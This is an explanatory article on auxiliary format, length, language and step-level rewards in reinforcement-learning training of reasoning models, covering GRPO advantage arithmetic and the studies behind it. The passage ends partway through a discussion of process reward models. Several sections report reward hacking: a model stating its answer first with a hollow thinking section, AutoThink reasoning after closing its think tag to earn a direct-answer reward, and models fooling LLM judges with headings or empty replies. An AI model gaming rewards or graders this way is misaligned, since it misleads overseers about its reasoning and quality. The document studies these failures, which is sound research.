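# Auxiliary format, length and step-level rewards in the training of reasoning models

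## Reinforcement learning for reasoning models and what an auxiliary reward changes

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working, called the chain of thought, before answering. Developers make these models largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. For mathematics and code, the score can be 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A reward that depends only on whether the final result is correct is called an outcome reward.

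Many developers add auxiliary rewards to the outcome reward. These extra terms reward other things, such as putting the reasoning inside the right tags, keeping the response short, taking a sound intermediate step or making a well-formed call to a search engine. They are often small, around a tenth of the outcome reward. But the most common training algorithm for this work rescales the rewards before using them, and a term that small can then count as much as the reward for the answer itself.

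### From a question to an update

Much of the open work follows a pattern that DeepSeek published in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) classify it as "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" to distinguish it from older training on human preferences, where a learned model of people's judgments supplies the score.

At each training step in DeepSeek's set-up, the model receives 32 questions and writes 16 responses, called rollouts, to each. A rollout could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and later in training up to twice that. Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. A rule-based program, called the checker, then scores each rollout. In mathematics, it compares the answer given in an agreed place, such as a box, with the known answer. In programming, it compiles the code and runs tests.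 One update of the model's weights uses all 512 scored rollouts, and the next step starts with new questions. Over 10,400 steps, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model DeepSeek trained this way, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students.

The update needs one number per rollout, the advantage: how much better that rollout scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the tokens of the rollout more likely in future, a negative one makes them less likely. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), takes its baseline from the other rollouts for the same question:

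*advantage* = (*reward* − *mean reward of the group*) / *standard deviation of the group's rewards*

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 and still used it for the specialist models behind *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). A clip on how far an update can shift any token's probability keeps the training from lurching. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, so a bad step inside a correct solution gets the same encouragement as the good ones. (The usual loss also averages over each rollout's tokens, which brings in a separate bias on length.)

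With a pure outcome reward, a rollout's advantage depends only on whether it is correct and on how many rollouts in its group are correct and wrong. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) simplifies the advantage of each correct rollout to √(wrong/correct). If one rollout in four is correct, it gets √3, about 1.73, and each of the three failures gets −0.58. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are all zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) calls such questions zero-variance prompts, and they contribute nothing to the gradient.

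Groups whose attempts all fail or all succeed are not rare. If a model solves a question 5% of the time and its attempts are independent, a group of 16 will be all wrong with probability 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. At a 1% success rate, the probability is 85%. The same arithmetic applies to easy questions, where groups can be all correct. *EFRame* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives hard questions a second try. When the first few rollouts all fail, it samples about 20 more at a higher temperature, which adds randomness, and keeps only the successes.

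### What developers add, and why

Some reward terms are meant to make the output readable for people and programs. A format reward is given for placing the reasoning and the answer in the required tags or structure, which makes the reasoning easy to inspect and the answer easy to extract. DeepSeek-R1's training also included a reward for staying in one language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese within a single chain of thought. DeepSeek kept this reward although its tests showed that it slightly reduced performance.

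Developers usually add a length penalty, a reward term that falls as the response gets longer, to save computing time. *DeepSeek-V4* uses length penalties to help offer three levels of reasoning effort in one model. DeepSeek trained separate specialists under different length penalties and context windows, then combined them. On Apex, a hard mathematics benchmark, the larger V4 model scores 27.4% at the "High" level and 38.3% at "Max", which was trained with milder length penalties. Max also uses a longer context and a special instruction, so the gap can't be attributed to the penalty alone.

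A length term can also keep a model from raising its main reward by writing longer answers. *How2Everything* (2026) describes models that learn to write how-to procedures, with an automatic yes-or-no score as the main reward. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 48.6 on the paper's benchmark when a second term kept its answers close in length to a reference text. In a preliminary run without that term, it scored 67.0, and its answers grew from 97 tokens to 149. The paper attributes the extra 18 points to verbosity.

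Another criticism of outcome rewards is that they carry too little information. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the reward is zero at every token except the last, so it doesn't show which of several thousand tokens led to the result. A step-level reward is given at the end of each reasoning step, often using a score from a process reward model (PRM), a second model that grades steps. Partial credit is a graded reward for a result that meets some of the requirements, so a model that never fully succeeds can still learn from its better attempts.

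Training models that call tools adds further reward terms. *Knowledge is Not Enough* (2026) gives a reward of 1 for solving the task, adds 0.1 for a well-formed call that runs, and subtracts 0.1 for a well-formed call that fails and 0.2 for a malformed or invented call. *ToolSciVer* (2026), on checking scientific claims against visual evidence, combines correctness, format, length and tool use in a single reward. It also favours correct rollouts that use few tool calls.

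*Magistral* (2025), from the French company Mistral, gives a full set of reward weights. A response without the required structure gets 0 and is not graded further. A response with the right structure gets 0.1, plus 0.9 if the answer is correct and another 0.1 if the problem, reasoning and answer are all in the same language. A response close to the maximum length loses up to 0.1.

### Reward hacking

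Each of these terms rewards something a program can measure in place of what the developer wants. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking as behaviour that maximises the measured reward while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. They trace it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also cite a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues, under which hacking occurs only when optimising the imperfect reward lowers expected performance on the true reward.

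With auxiliary rewards, a behavior can meet one definition but not the other. A model that puts a blind guess inside correctly formatted tags has bypassed the objective. Whether it has also hacked the reward in the strict sense depends on how its accuracy compares with that of a model trained without the tag reward.

DeepSeek kept learned reward models, including PRMs, out of its reasoning training because it had seen large-scale reinforcement learning exploit them. For general questions it used a learned preference reward, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, since longer exposure could lead to hacking. Rule-based rewards do not rule out hacking either. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a tool-use benchmark on which R1-Zero exploited loopholes in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for its sibling DeepSeek-V3. The comparison covers one model family under one protocol, and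 the survey calls the evidence suggestive.

### Four rollouts

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and the right tags earn a bonus of 0.1. The table gives the advantages for two groups of four rollouts. In the mixed group, two answers are correct. In the other, all four are wrong and one has the right tags.

| Group | Rollout | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
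| Mixed | correct, tagged | 1.1 | 1.09 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | correct, untagged | 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Mixed | wrong, tagged | 0.1 | −0.90 | −1.00 |
| Mixed | wrong, untagged | 0 | −1.09 | −1.00 |
| All wrong | wrong, tagged | 0.1 | 1.73 | 0 |
| All wrong | wrong, untagged (three of these) | 0 | −0.58 | 0 |

The mixed group behaves as intended. Its rewards have a mean of 0.55 and a standard deviation of about 0.50. Correctness determines whether each advantage is positive or negative, and the bonus moves the advantage by roughly a tenth.

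In the all-wrong group, the mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is 0.043. The wrong answer in tags scores 0.1, which is 0.075 above the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation turns that into an advantage of 1.73. The result would be the same if the bonus were 1 or 0.001. A lone correct answer among four would also get 1.73 from a pure outcome reward, so the training reinforces a wrong answer in tags as strongly as it would reinforce the only right answer to a hard question. Without the bonus, this group would have had no effect on the model.

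The numbers in the table are also realistic. *R3S* (2026), on multilingual reasoning, gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer that meets its requirements on format, language and repetition, 0.1 for a wrong answer that meets them, and 0 otherwise. If every answer in a group is wrong and only one meets the requirements, the group has exactly the rewards in the lower half of the table.

### Why the weight cancels

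Adding an auxiliary score *b* with weight *w* to the outcome reward *c* makes the total reward *c* + *w*·*b*. If every rollout in a group has the same *c*, then *c* drops out when GRPO subtracts the group mean, leaving *w* times (*b* − mean of *b*). GRPO then divides this by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is *w* times the standard deviation of *b*, so *w* cancels. In such groups, the auxiliary score therefore has the same effect on the advantage however small its weight.

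*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (Gwak and Ritter, 2026) derives this result with some qualifications. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero (10⁻⁶ in the paper's), so the cancellation is approximate. The constant hardly matters, because in the all-wrong group above, the weight of the tag bonus would have to fall to about two millionths before the advantage halved. Some software computes the standard deviation with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, which changes the advantages from 1.73 and −0.58 to 1.5 and −0.5, but they still don't depend on the weight. The size of the update also depends on the gradients and the clipping, not only on the advantage.

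Gwak and Ritter cap the auxiliary term at 0.05 either way, against a gap of 2 between the two answer rewards, so it can never lift a bad answer above a good one. It is easy to overlook that this cap does not limit the advantages in a unanimous group. They point out that the term can therefore create a training signal in such groups, where the answer reward alone gives none, and that the group may have agreed on a wrong answer. They trained a small model on 30 competition problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer instead of correctness. Adding terms based on the model's own confidence and the pattern of its uncertainty raised average accuracy on four benchmarks by about 2 percentage points over the same method without them. Because added variation within groups might produce such gains whatever the terms measure, they also ran a control with random scores. An auxiliary term that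 acts at full strength in unanimous groups need not do harm, but much depends on whether it rewards something useful, and rewarding a tag on a wrong answer is not useful.

In mixed groups the weight of the format reward does matter, and a large weight can cause its own problems. DeepSeek-R1 gave accuracy and format equal weight. With a format bonus of 1, the mixed group in the table would have rewards of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the correct untagged answer and the wrong tagged one would both get an advantage of zero. Even a bonus of 0.1 can give a correct answer a negative advantage, and *GDEPO* (2026) proves that this can happen with summed rewards in general. In a group of 16 rollouts, 14 might be correct and tagged, one correct and untagged, and one wrong and tagged. The mean reward is then 1.03, and the correct untagged answer, with a reward of 1.0, gets an advantage of −0.13 after division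 by the standard deviation.

Hard questions are vulnerable to reward hacking for a second reason, unrelated to the standard deviation. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) concludes from the reward function itself that a format reward invites hacking on problems where the model rarely answers correctly but can easily produce the right format. If correct answers are very rare, nearly all of the training signal comes from the format reward.

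A bonus for using the required tags stops affecting training once every rollout includes them, because subtracting the group's mean reward cancels it. A penalty on every token continues to have an effect throughout training, because rollouts almost never have the same length. Even when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong, the penalty gives shorter rollouts a higher reward. This may be what the developer wants for correct answers, but among wrong answers it favours the attempt that stopped earliest.

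### Ways around the division

One remedy is to skip dividing by the group's standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, as described in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), uses only the reward minus the group mean, which keeps a bonus of 0.1 at its nominal size. Mistral also subtracts the group mean, but then divides by the standard deviation across a whole minibatch of many groups. If the two groups in the table made up a minibatch, the tagged wrong answer would get an advantage of 0.21 instead of 1.73, while the best rollout in the mixed group would get 1.54. *GDPO* (2026) normalises each reward separately before adding them.

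Another remedy is to discard groups in which every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. Mistral drops groups with zero advantage, but its formula keeps any group in which two rollouts differ in reward, so an all-wrong group stays in if one response is badly formatted. *FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, filters on the raw task rewards before adding the length penalty, and applies that penalty only to successful runs. The length term then acts only in groups with both successes and failures, where its weight still controls how much it counts relative to the task reward.

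## Format and language rewards in DeepSeek-R1 and its replications

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a single auxiliary reward, for format. The prompt template describes an assistant that first thinks and then answers. It asks for the reasoning inside a pair of think tags and the answer inside a pair of answer tags, and then comes the question. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the reward as a sum of two terms with the same weight:

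*reward* = *accuracy* + *format*

The accuracy term is an outcome reward, and the format term rewards the model for putting its reasoning between the think tags. DeepSeek kept its demands to this structure so that it could watch the reasoning develop without steering the content. (The paper's introduction describes the reward as based solely on correct answers, which leaves out the format term.)

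The format reward thus serves both human readers and the parser, the part of the checker that extracts the answer. A program can check the tags without evaluating the reasoning. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, the documentation of a training library, describes a ready-made format reward that returns 1.0 if think tags enclose the reasoning and 0.0 otherwise. Its example of a passing response has only "This is my reasoning." between the tags.

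### Learning the format without a format reward

A separate format reward may not be needed to make answers parseable. If the checker looks for the answer only inside the answer tags, a correct answer anywhere else scores 0, so the outcome reward already favours using the tags. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) used this set-up on a base model, meaning one that has only been pretrained on text. With a suitable prompt, the model often produced the right format from the start, and it learned to do so consistently early in training. *InftyThink+* (2026) also argues that a separate format reward is largely redundant, in its case for a model that reasons in rounds and passes a summary from each round to the next. If the parser can't split a round into its parts, the loop stops and the rollout fails.

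A strict parser does discard correct answers, though. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of 226,000 responses that checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation.

In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For comparison, they also tested a harsher reward that gave −1 to any response that broke the required format, for example by not putting the final answer in a box. Under this penalty, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B struggled with the format. Its responses quickly grew longer without becoming more accurate, and then training collapsed. With the plain correctness reward, its average on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0%. Qwen-2.5-7B followed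 the format from the beginning, but with the penalty it too lost accuracy later in training, and its chains of thought became much shorter.

The way GRPO computes advantages suggests why the penalty hurts a weak model. Suppose one response in a group of four uses the box and is wrong, and one of the three unboxed responses is correct. If a boxed wrong answer gets 0 and every unboxed response gets −1, the boxed wrong answer has an advantage of 1.73 and the correct answer has −0.58. With a bonus of 0.1 for the box and a parser that can find unboxed answers, the correct response would get the highest reward. Zeng and colleagues' result is therefore evidence mainly against strict penalties on models that can't yet follow the format. It is weaker evidence about small bonuses, and it rests on training curves for two models.

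A format reward can also be impossible to earn. Open-R1, Hugging Face's open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, used one on small distilled models, which DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1's outputs. Qwen and Llama models picked up the format almost immediately, but the distilled models did not. *Chat template foot gun with DeepSeek distilled models and RL format reward*, written by project member lewtun in February 2025, traced the problem to the chat template, the fixed text that wraps each turn of a conversation. DeepSeek's template puts the opening think tag into the prompt, so the model's output contains only the closing tag, but the reward function looked for both.

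Every rollout got a format reward of 0, so the reward had no effect on training. One fix from the discussion adds the missing tag back before scoring. The project eventually let users supply their own template, and lewtun concluded that the distilled models probably don't need a format reward.

Another member reported a different failure in the same thread. SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct learned both accuracy and format when training began with a warm-up, in which the size of the updates rises gradually. Without the warm-up, it learned accuracy faster, but its format reward stayed at 0. This result comes from a single run, though a second user described something similar.

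### The language-consistency reward

To keep R1 from mixing languages as R1-Zero had, DeepSeek rewarded it for the share of its words in the target language:

*language reward* = *words in the target language* / *all words in the chain of thought*

DeepSeek added this fraction directly to the rest of the reward, for both reasoning and general questions. It also removed mixed-language chains of thought when it selected about 600,000 reasoning samples for a later round of fine-tuning. R1's readability therefore does not come from the reward alone.

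DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward by training one of its distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. The model's language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. The model trained with the reward performed comparably in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. DeepSeek plotted these results without giving the numbers, and justified the loss in performance by people's preference for reasoning they can read.

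GRPO can turn a very small drop in such a reward into a large penalty. If four rollouts are correct and properly tagged, but one has 2% of its words in Chinese while the other three are entirely in English, that one gets an advantage of −1.73 and the others get 0.58. With a pure outcome reward, a single wrong answer among four would also get −1.73. So training can discourage a correct solution as strongly as a wrong one because of a few foreign words.

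*The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on outcomes causes models to mix languages. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct switched languages on 8.8% of Chinese-language problems from MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family, did so on 77.4%. In a smaller model's training run, responses that switched languages did better than single-language ones in the same group, so GRPO reinforced the switching. Some of the switching looks practical. In a Chinese sentence about division by zero, a model wrote the English word "undefined", which is a single token and less ambiguous than the Chinese alternatives.

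Li and colleagues then blocked QwQ-32B-Preview from producing English text in answer to Chinese prompts. This lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.6 percentage points but raised it on fill-in problems from the Chinese college entrance examination. They suggest that the model reasons better in Chinese on the exam problems but still switches to English out of habit. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that mixing increases with problem difficulty and occurs mostly in the reasoning, while the final answer tends to stay in the user's language. In *x1* (2026), responses that mixed languages more than the original model's had a net benefit of 0.85% on a multilingual competition benchmark, compared with 0.11% for those that mixed less.

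These findings make it plausible that the language reward slightly reduces performance, but they don't measure the reduction. Blocking tokens in a finished model removes something it learned to rely on, whereas a model trained with the language reward can adapt. Li and colleagues' tests also cast some doubt on DeepSeek's observation that R1-Zero switches languages more than R1. In their tests, R1-Zero switched on 10.9% of Chinese problems and R1 on 27.1%. They suspect that the discrepancy comes from their sampling method, which always took the most likely next token.

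### Rewarding the format alone

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) removed the outcome reward. In one experiment, a response got a reward of 1 if it contained a non-empty box, whatever was in the box, and 0 otherwise. After 300 steps of GRPO, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. On Llama and OLMo models, rewards without information about correctness brought little improvement or reduced accuracy.

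Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write Python code explains much of the gain. Before this training, 65% of its MATH-500 responses contained Python code, although nothing ran the code and the model had to predict the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After 150 steps with the format reward, about 93% of responses contained code and overall accuracy was 71.4%, higher than at the end of the run. The model had switched from prose to code on 152 of the 500 problems, and its accuracy on them had risen from 23.7% to 78.3%. These problems account for about three quarters of the net gain at that point.

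Two further experiments support this account. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to responses that did not contain the word "python", the improvement disappeared. When they made the untrained model begin every response with a statement that it would use Python, its accuracy rose to 64.4%, slightly above the 63.2% it reached after 300 steps of training with the format reward.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that Shao and colleagues' paper and several like it underreport how well the models performed before training. They argue that part of the improvement may come from the model learning to work with the evaluation's format, which a better prompt or parser could achieve without training. Zeng and colleagues' results support this objection, since their untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scores 63.6% on MATH-500, almost exactly what Shao and colleagues' model scored after training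 with the format reward. Shao and colleagues also found the model so sensitive to its prompt that irrelevant placeholder text could raise its score before training.

Memorised answers may also contribute. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that such rewards cause Qwen models to recall memorised answers, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites evidence that MATH-500 and other test sets leaked into Qwen-Math's training data. Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME competition fit this idea. On the 2024 problems, training with the format reward raised scores by 10.3 points, compared with 15.3 for rewarding correct answers. On the 2025 problems, which were written after the models' training data ended, rewards that didn't use the correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

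In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues add that GRPO's clipping tends to amplify whatever a model already does often, even when the rewards carry no information. They conclude that large gains on Qwen models need not reflect a real improvement in capability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues more generally that training on random rewards helps if the starting model can already produce useful behaviour from the prompt. In its experiment, two versions of a model trained on identical rollouts with identical random rewards, and one changed more than the other. A rise in scores after adding a format reward is therefore weak evidence of better reasoning, unless the untrained model was given a good prompt and the gain also appears in a second model family.

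### Correct tags, poor contents

A model can follow a required format without using it for its intended purpose. *Med-RLVR* (2025) follows a 3-billion-parameter base model as it learns to answer multiple-choice medical questions. The model ignored the format at first, but later followed it fully and reasoned more concisely. It then entered a stage that the paper labels "Direct Answer Hacker", in which it opened its thinking section by stating the answer, for example that C was correct, and justified the choice afterwards. The thinking became drastically shorter. The tags were still in order and the answer could be right, but the thinking section no longer showed how the model had reached it. Proper reasoning later returned, though not in every response.

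Some developers train hybrid models that can either think at length or answer directly, and give a higher reward for a correct direct answer because it takes less compute. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes how the AutoThink model exploited this reward. The prompt had already opened the think tag, and the model closed it with its first token, so the program classified the response as a direct answer. The model then reasoned after the closing tag. On AIME 2024, the responses classified as direct used an extremely high number of tokens on average.

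A correctly formatted response can also contain a wrong answer. OLMo2-7B-SFT, one of the models in Shao and colleagues' experiments, became less accurate when trained on the format reward alone. It also tended to write code, but the code made its answers worse. When the reward also required the response to contain no Python, accuracy rose by 8.9 points.

A format reward that looks easy to exploit is not always exploited. *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model whose thinking section had to be at least three lines long, a requirement it could easily have met by padding. On 1,319 grade-school word problems, the trained model wrote 6.13 lines on average, about twice the minimum. The larger format problem was that one configuration often put correct answers in the wrong tag. A more flexible parser raised that configuration's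 measured accuracy by 9.2 points.

*SAIL-RL* (2025) tries to discourage empty reasoning by multiplying three scores: whether the model chose correctly between thinking and answering directly, how good the thinking was, and whether the answer was right. If any score is 0, the product is 0, so a lucky guess after irrelevant reasoning gets nothing from this part of the reward. The format reward is a separate term, so a wrong answer can still receive it. The thinking score depends on a judge, which a model may learn to mislead.

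### A judge misled by headings

Formatting can earn a reward even when the developer didn't intend it to. Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o judged each answer against a reference answer, using a long grading prompt full of examples, and the model got 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Around step 400, the model's score on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had not trained on, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs in the series did this.

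At the end of training, Su examined 150 SimpleQA responses. The judge had accepted 31.3% of them, but 85% of those accepted did not contain the reference answer. Only 6.7% of all 150 responses contained it, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 8.0%. (The post's opening summary gives the 6.7% as a share of the accepted responses, but its table shows it as a share of all responses.) The judge's acceptance rate was stable, staying between 32% and 34% in five repeat gradings.

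The style had changed. On HotpotQA, 59% of the responses had headings and 55% had an invented "Key context" section, compared with at most 22% and 13% in the other runs. The responses were also longer and used bold text and bullet points.

Su asked GPT-4o to rewrite various models' answers with headings and bullets without changing the content. The judge's scores rose by 7 to 13 points for models that had not learned to exploit the judge. The exploiting model's HotpotQA score fell by 4 points, which Su takes as a sign that it had already found the style the judge favours most. But its SimpleQA score rose by 10 points, so its style could apparently still be improved. GPT-4o may also have improved the content of a few answers despite the instructions, which would exaggerate the effect of style.

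Su then switched to a five-line prompt instructing the grader to check only whether the answer means the same as the reference. The problem has not returned in many later runs, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because it had appeared in only one of 16 runs with the old prompt.

Gupta and Joshi list cruder cases. With one judge that was susceptible to typical opening phrases, 94.26% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:". With another, training collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly because the model had learned to give empty responses, which the judge accepted. They also summarise a controlled experiment on how easy such a flaw must be to find before a model exploits it. When a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was instead opening with "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did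 not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

### Several formats in one training run

Nearly all of this work uses one template per training run. *PrAg-PO* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) mixed 13 templates in a run, and 35 for one of its models. Some ask for think and answer tags, some leave the reasoning free-form, some begin with "Let's think step by step", and some require a separate section where the model checks its work. Each question gets a random template, and all eight rollouts in its group share it, so their rewards remain comparable.

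The reward is the sum of an accuracy term, which is 0 or 1, and a format term between 0 and 1 that depends on the template. The format term gives partial credit when only some of the required tags are present, gives no credit for a duplicated tag, and ignores their order. For templates without a required structure, the format term is always 1, which cancels out within the group.

Lu and colleagues compared this with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO with looser clipping. The table gives the average accuracy over all questions in five mathematics benchmarks.

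| Starting model | Before training | GRPO | DAPO | Mixed formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.4 | 48.4 | 49.6 | 51.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 | 62.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 32.9 | 54.1 | 60.7 | 62.0 |

The single-template runs collapsed after roughly 400 to 1,500 steps, while training with mixed formats kept improving past 2,000. Lu and colleagues think that a model trained on one template overfits to it, and that averaging over many templates weakens the effect of each one's peculiarities. The figures come from each run's best checkpoint, as measured on the benchmarks themselves, which gives longer runs more chances at a high score.

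Lu and colleagues also tried the mixed templates without the format rewards. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B then mostly did not follow the instructions and reasoned in its usual free form. Its accuracy was consistently lower, and training collapsed at about 1,500 steps. The format reward therefore improved accuracy here, whereas Zeng and colleagues found that it did harm. This could be because Zeng and colleagues imposed a penalty of −1 on base models, some of which could not yet follow the format, while Lu and colleagues gave a bonus with partial credit to models that learned to use tags quickly, and used it to make the model vary its reasoning. Their method postpones collapse, but a model may still collapse if training goes on long enough.

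## Summed step scores and the models that learned to repeat steps

Step-level rewards grade the reasoning itself rather than its format, usually with scores between 0 and 1 from a process reward model (PRM). By 2023, PRMs had become good at picking the best of many finished solutions, which suggested rewarding a model during training for every step that a PRM scored highly. In an October 2024 experiment, training a small model with summed PRM scores left it less than half as accurate as before.

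### Step labels from people

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), from OpenAI, trained a PRM on human labels. A model based on GPT-4 wrote solutions to problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, with one step per line. Labellers, who knew the right final answer, marked each step positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Only about 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, because the researchers chose mostly wrong solutions that their current PRM rated highly. They did so because each of these had to contain a mistake the PRM had missed.

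The labelling instructions define a neutral step as one that is reasonable, correct and easy to check. A positive step must also make progress towards the solution. In an early phase of the project, labellers extended solutions one step at a time, and many solutions got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "made frustratingly slow progress".

Training a PRM on such labels is ordinary fine-tuning in which a language model learns to predict the label after each step. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive, which made the PRM slightly better at picking solutions (78.2% correct, compared with 77.4%). A true but useless step could therefore score as highly as one that is key to solving the problem. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) did the same in its standard PRM training, where steps that GPT-4 labelled "unnecessary" count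 as 1, the same as correct ones.

### Step labels from sampled continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the labellers with a program. They define a good step as one from which a model can still reach the right answer. A model called the completer takes the solution up to that step and finishes it several times (eight in their main dataset). The hard label is 1 if any attempt reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. The soft label is the share of attempts that reach it, so three successes in eight give a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels after finding little difference between the two.

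Hard labels can mark a faulty step as correct. If the completer recovers from a faulty step one time in ten, the step has a 34% chance of getting a 1 with four attempts and a 57% chance with eight. Wang and colleagues checked the hard labels against their own hand labels for 160 steps from grade-school problems. The two agreed 86% of the time with four attempts per step and less often with more attempts, probably because of such false positives. A step that only repeats a correct line also usually gets a 1, because it leaves the completer about as able to finish the problem as before.

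Human annotators and sampled continuations are still the main sources of step labels, according to *LeanPRM* (2026), which gives PRM800K and Math-Shepherd as examples.

### Picking solutions and training on the scores

Lightman and colleagues ranked whole solutions by multiplying their step scores, which gives the PRM's estimate of the probability that every step is correct. On 500 held-out MATH problems, now known as MATH-500, the highest-ranked of 1,860 solutions per problem was correct 78.2% of the time. An outcome reward model (ORM), which learns from final answers alone and gives the whole solution one score, reached 72.4%, according to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

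Process reward models (PRMs) have a smaller advantage over outcome reward models (ORMs) on easy problems. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) compared the two on grade-school problems. Liu and colleagues report the paper's final-answer error rates as 14.8% with the ORM and 14.1% with the PRM, although the solutions the PRM chose contained fewer faulty steps.

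Lightman and colleagues deliberately left reinforcement learning out of their study. Wang and colleagues used it to train Mistral-7B, rewarding the model at the end of each step according to the PRM. Its accuracy on MATH rose from 28.6% to 33.0%, compared with 31.3% when an ORM gave a single reward at the end. The result was encouraging, but they did not compare the PRM with a reward for a correct final answer, which is the simplest alternative. They also limited sequences to 512 tokens, which leaves little room for padding.

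Before reinforcement learning, Wang and colleagues got 37.3% on MATH-500 by using the PRM to choose among 256 solutions, and 35.1% by majority vote. Afterwards, the PRM's choices scored 41.1%, below the vote's 42.3%. They suspect that the PRM was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model.

### Adding step scores to the success reward

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) made the missing comparison in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second network that learns to predict the remaining reward. Training reinforces each part of a response according to its return, the sum of all rewards from that point to the end.

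Their PRM used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as its base and followed the Math-Shepherd recipe, with eight completions per step and hard labels. The total reward for a solution was

*reward* = 5 × *correct* + *sum of the step scores*

where *correct* is 1 or 0. A further penalty discouraged the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

The table gives accuracy on the MATH test set. Greedy accuracy comes from always taking the most likely next token, and sampled accuracy from drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Training lasted five epochs, or passes through the data. Where accuracy fell during training, the table lists the epoch.

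| Reward | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Success reward alone | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| Success + ORM score | 30.57 | 27.12 |
| Success + step scores, epoch 1 | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| Success + normalised step scores, epoch 2 | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| Success + normalised step scores, epoch 5 | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| Success + step scores with Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| Success + step scores with Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
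| Success + step scores with Clip and Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

The ORM score made no difference. Gao and colleagues suggest that it adds no information when the training program can check the answer directly. The step scores greatly reduced accuracy. The 11.16% figure comes from early in the run, and accuracy fell further in later epochs.

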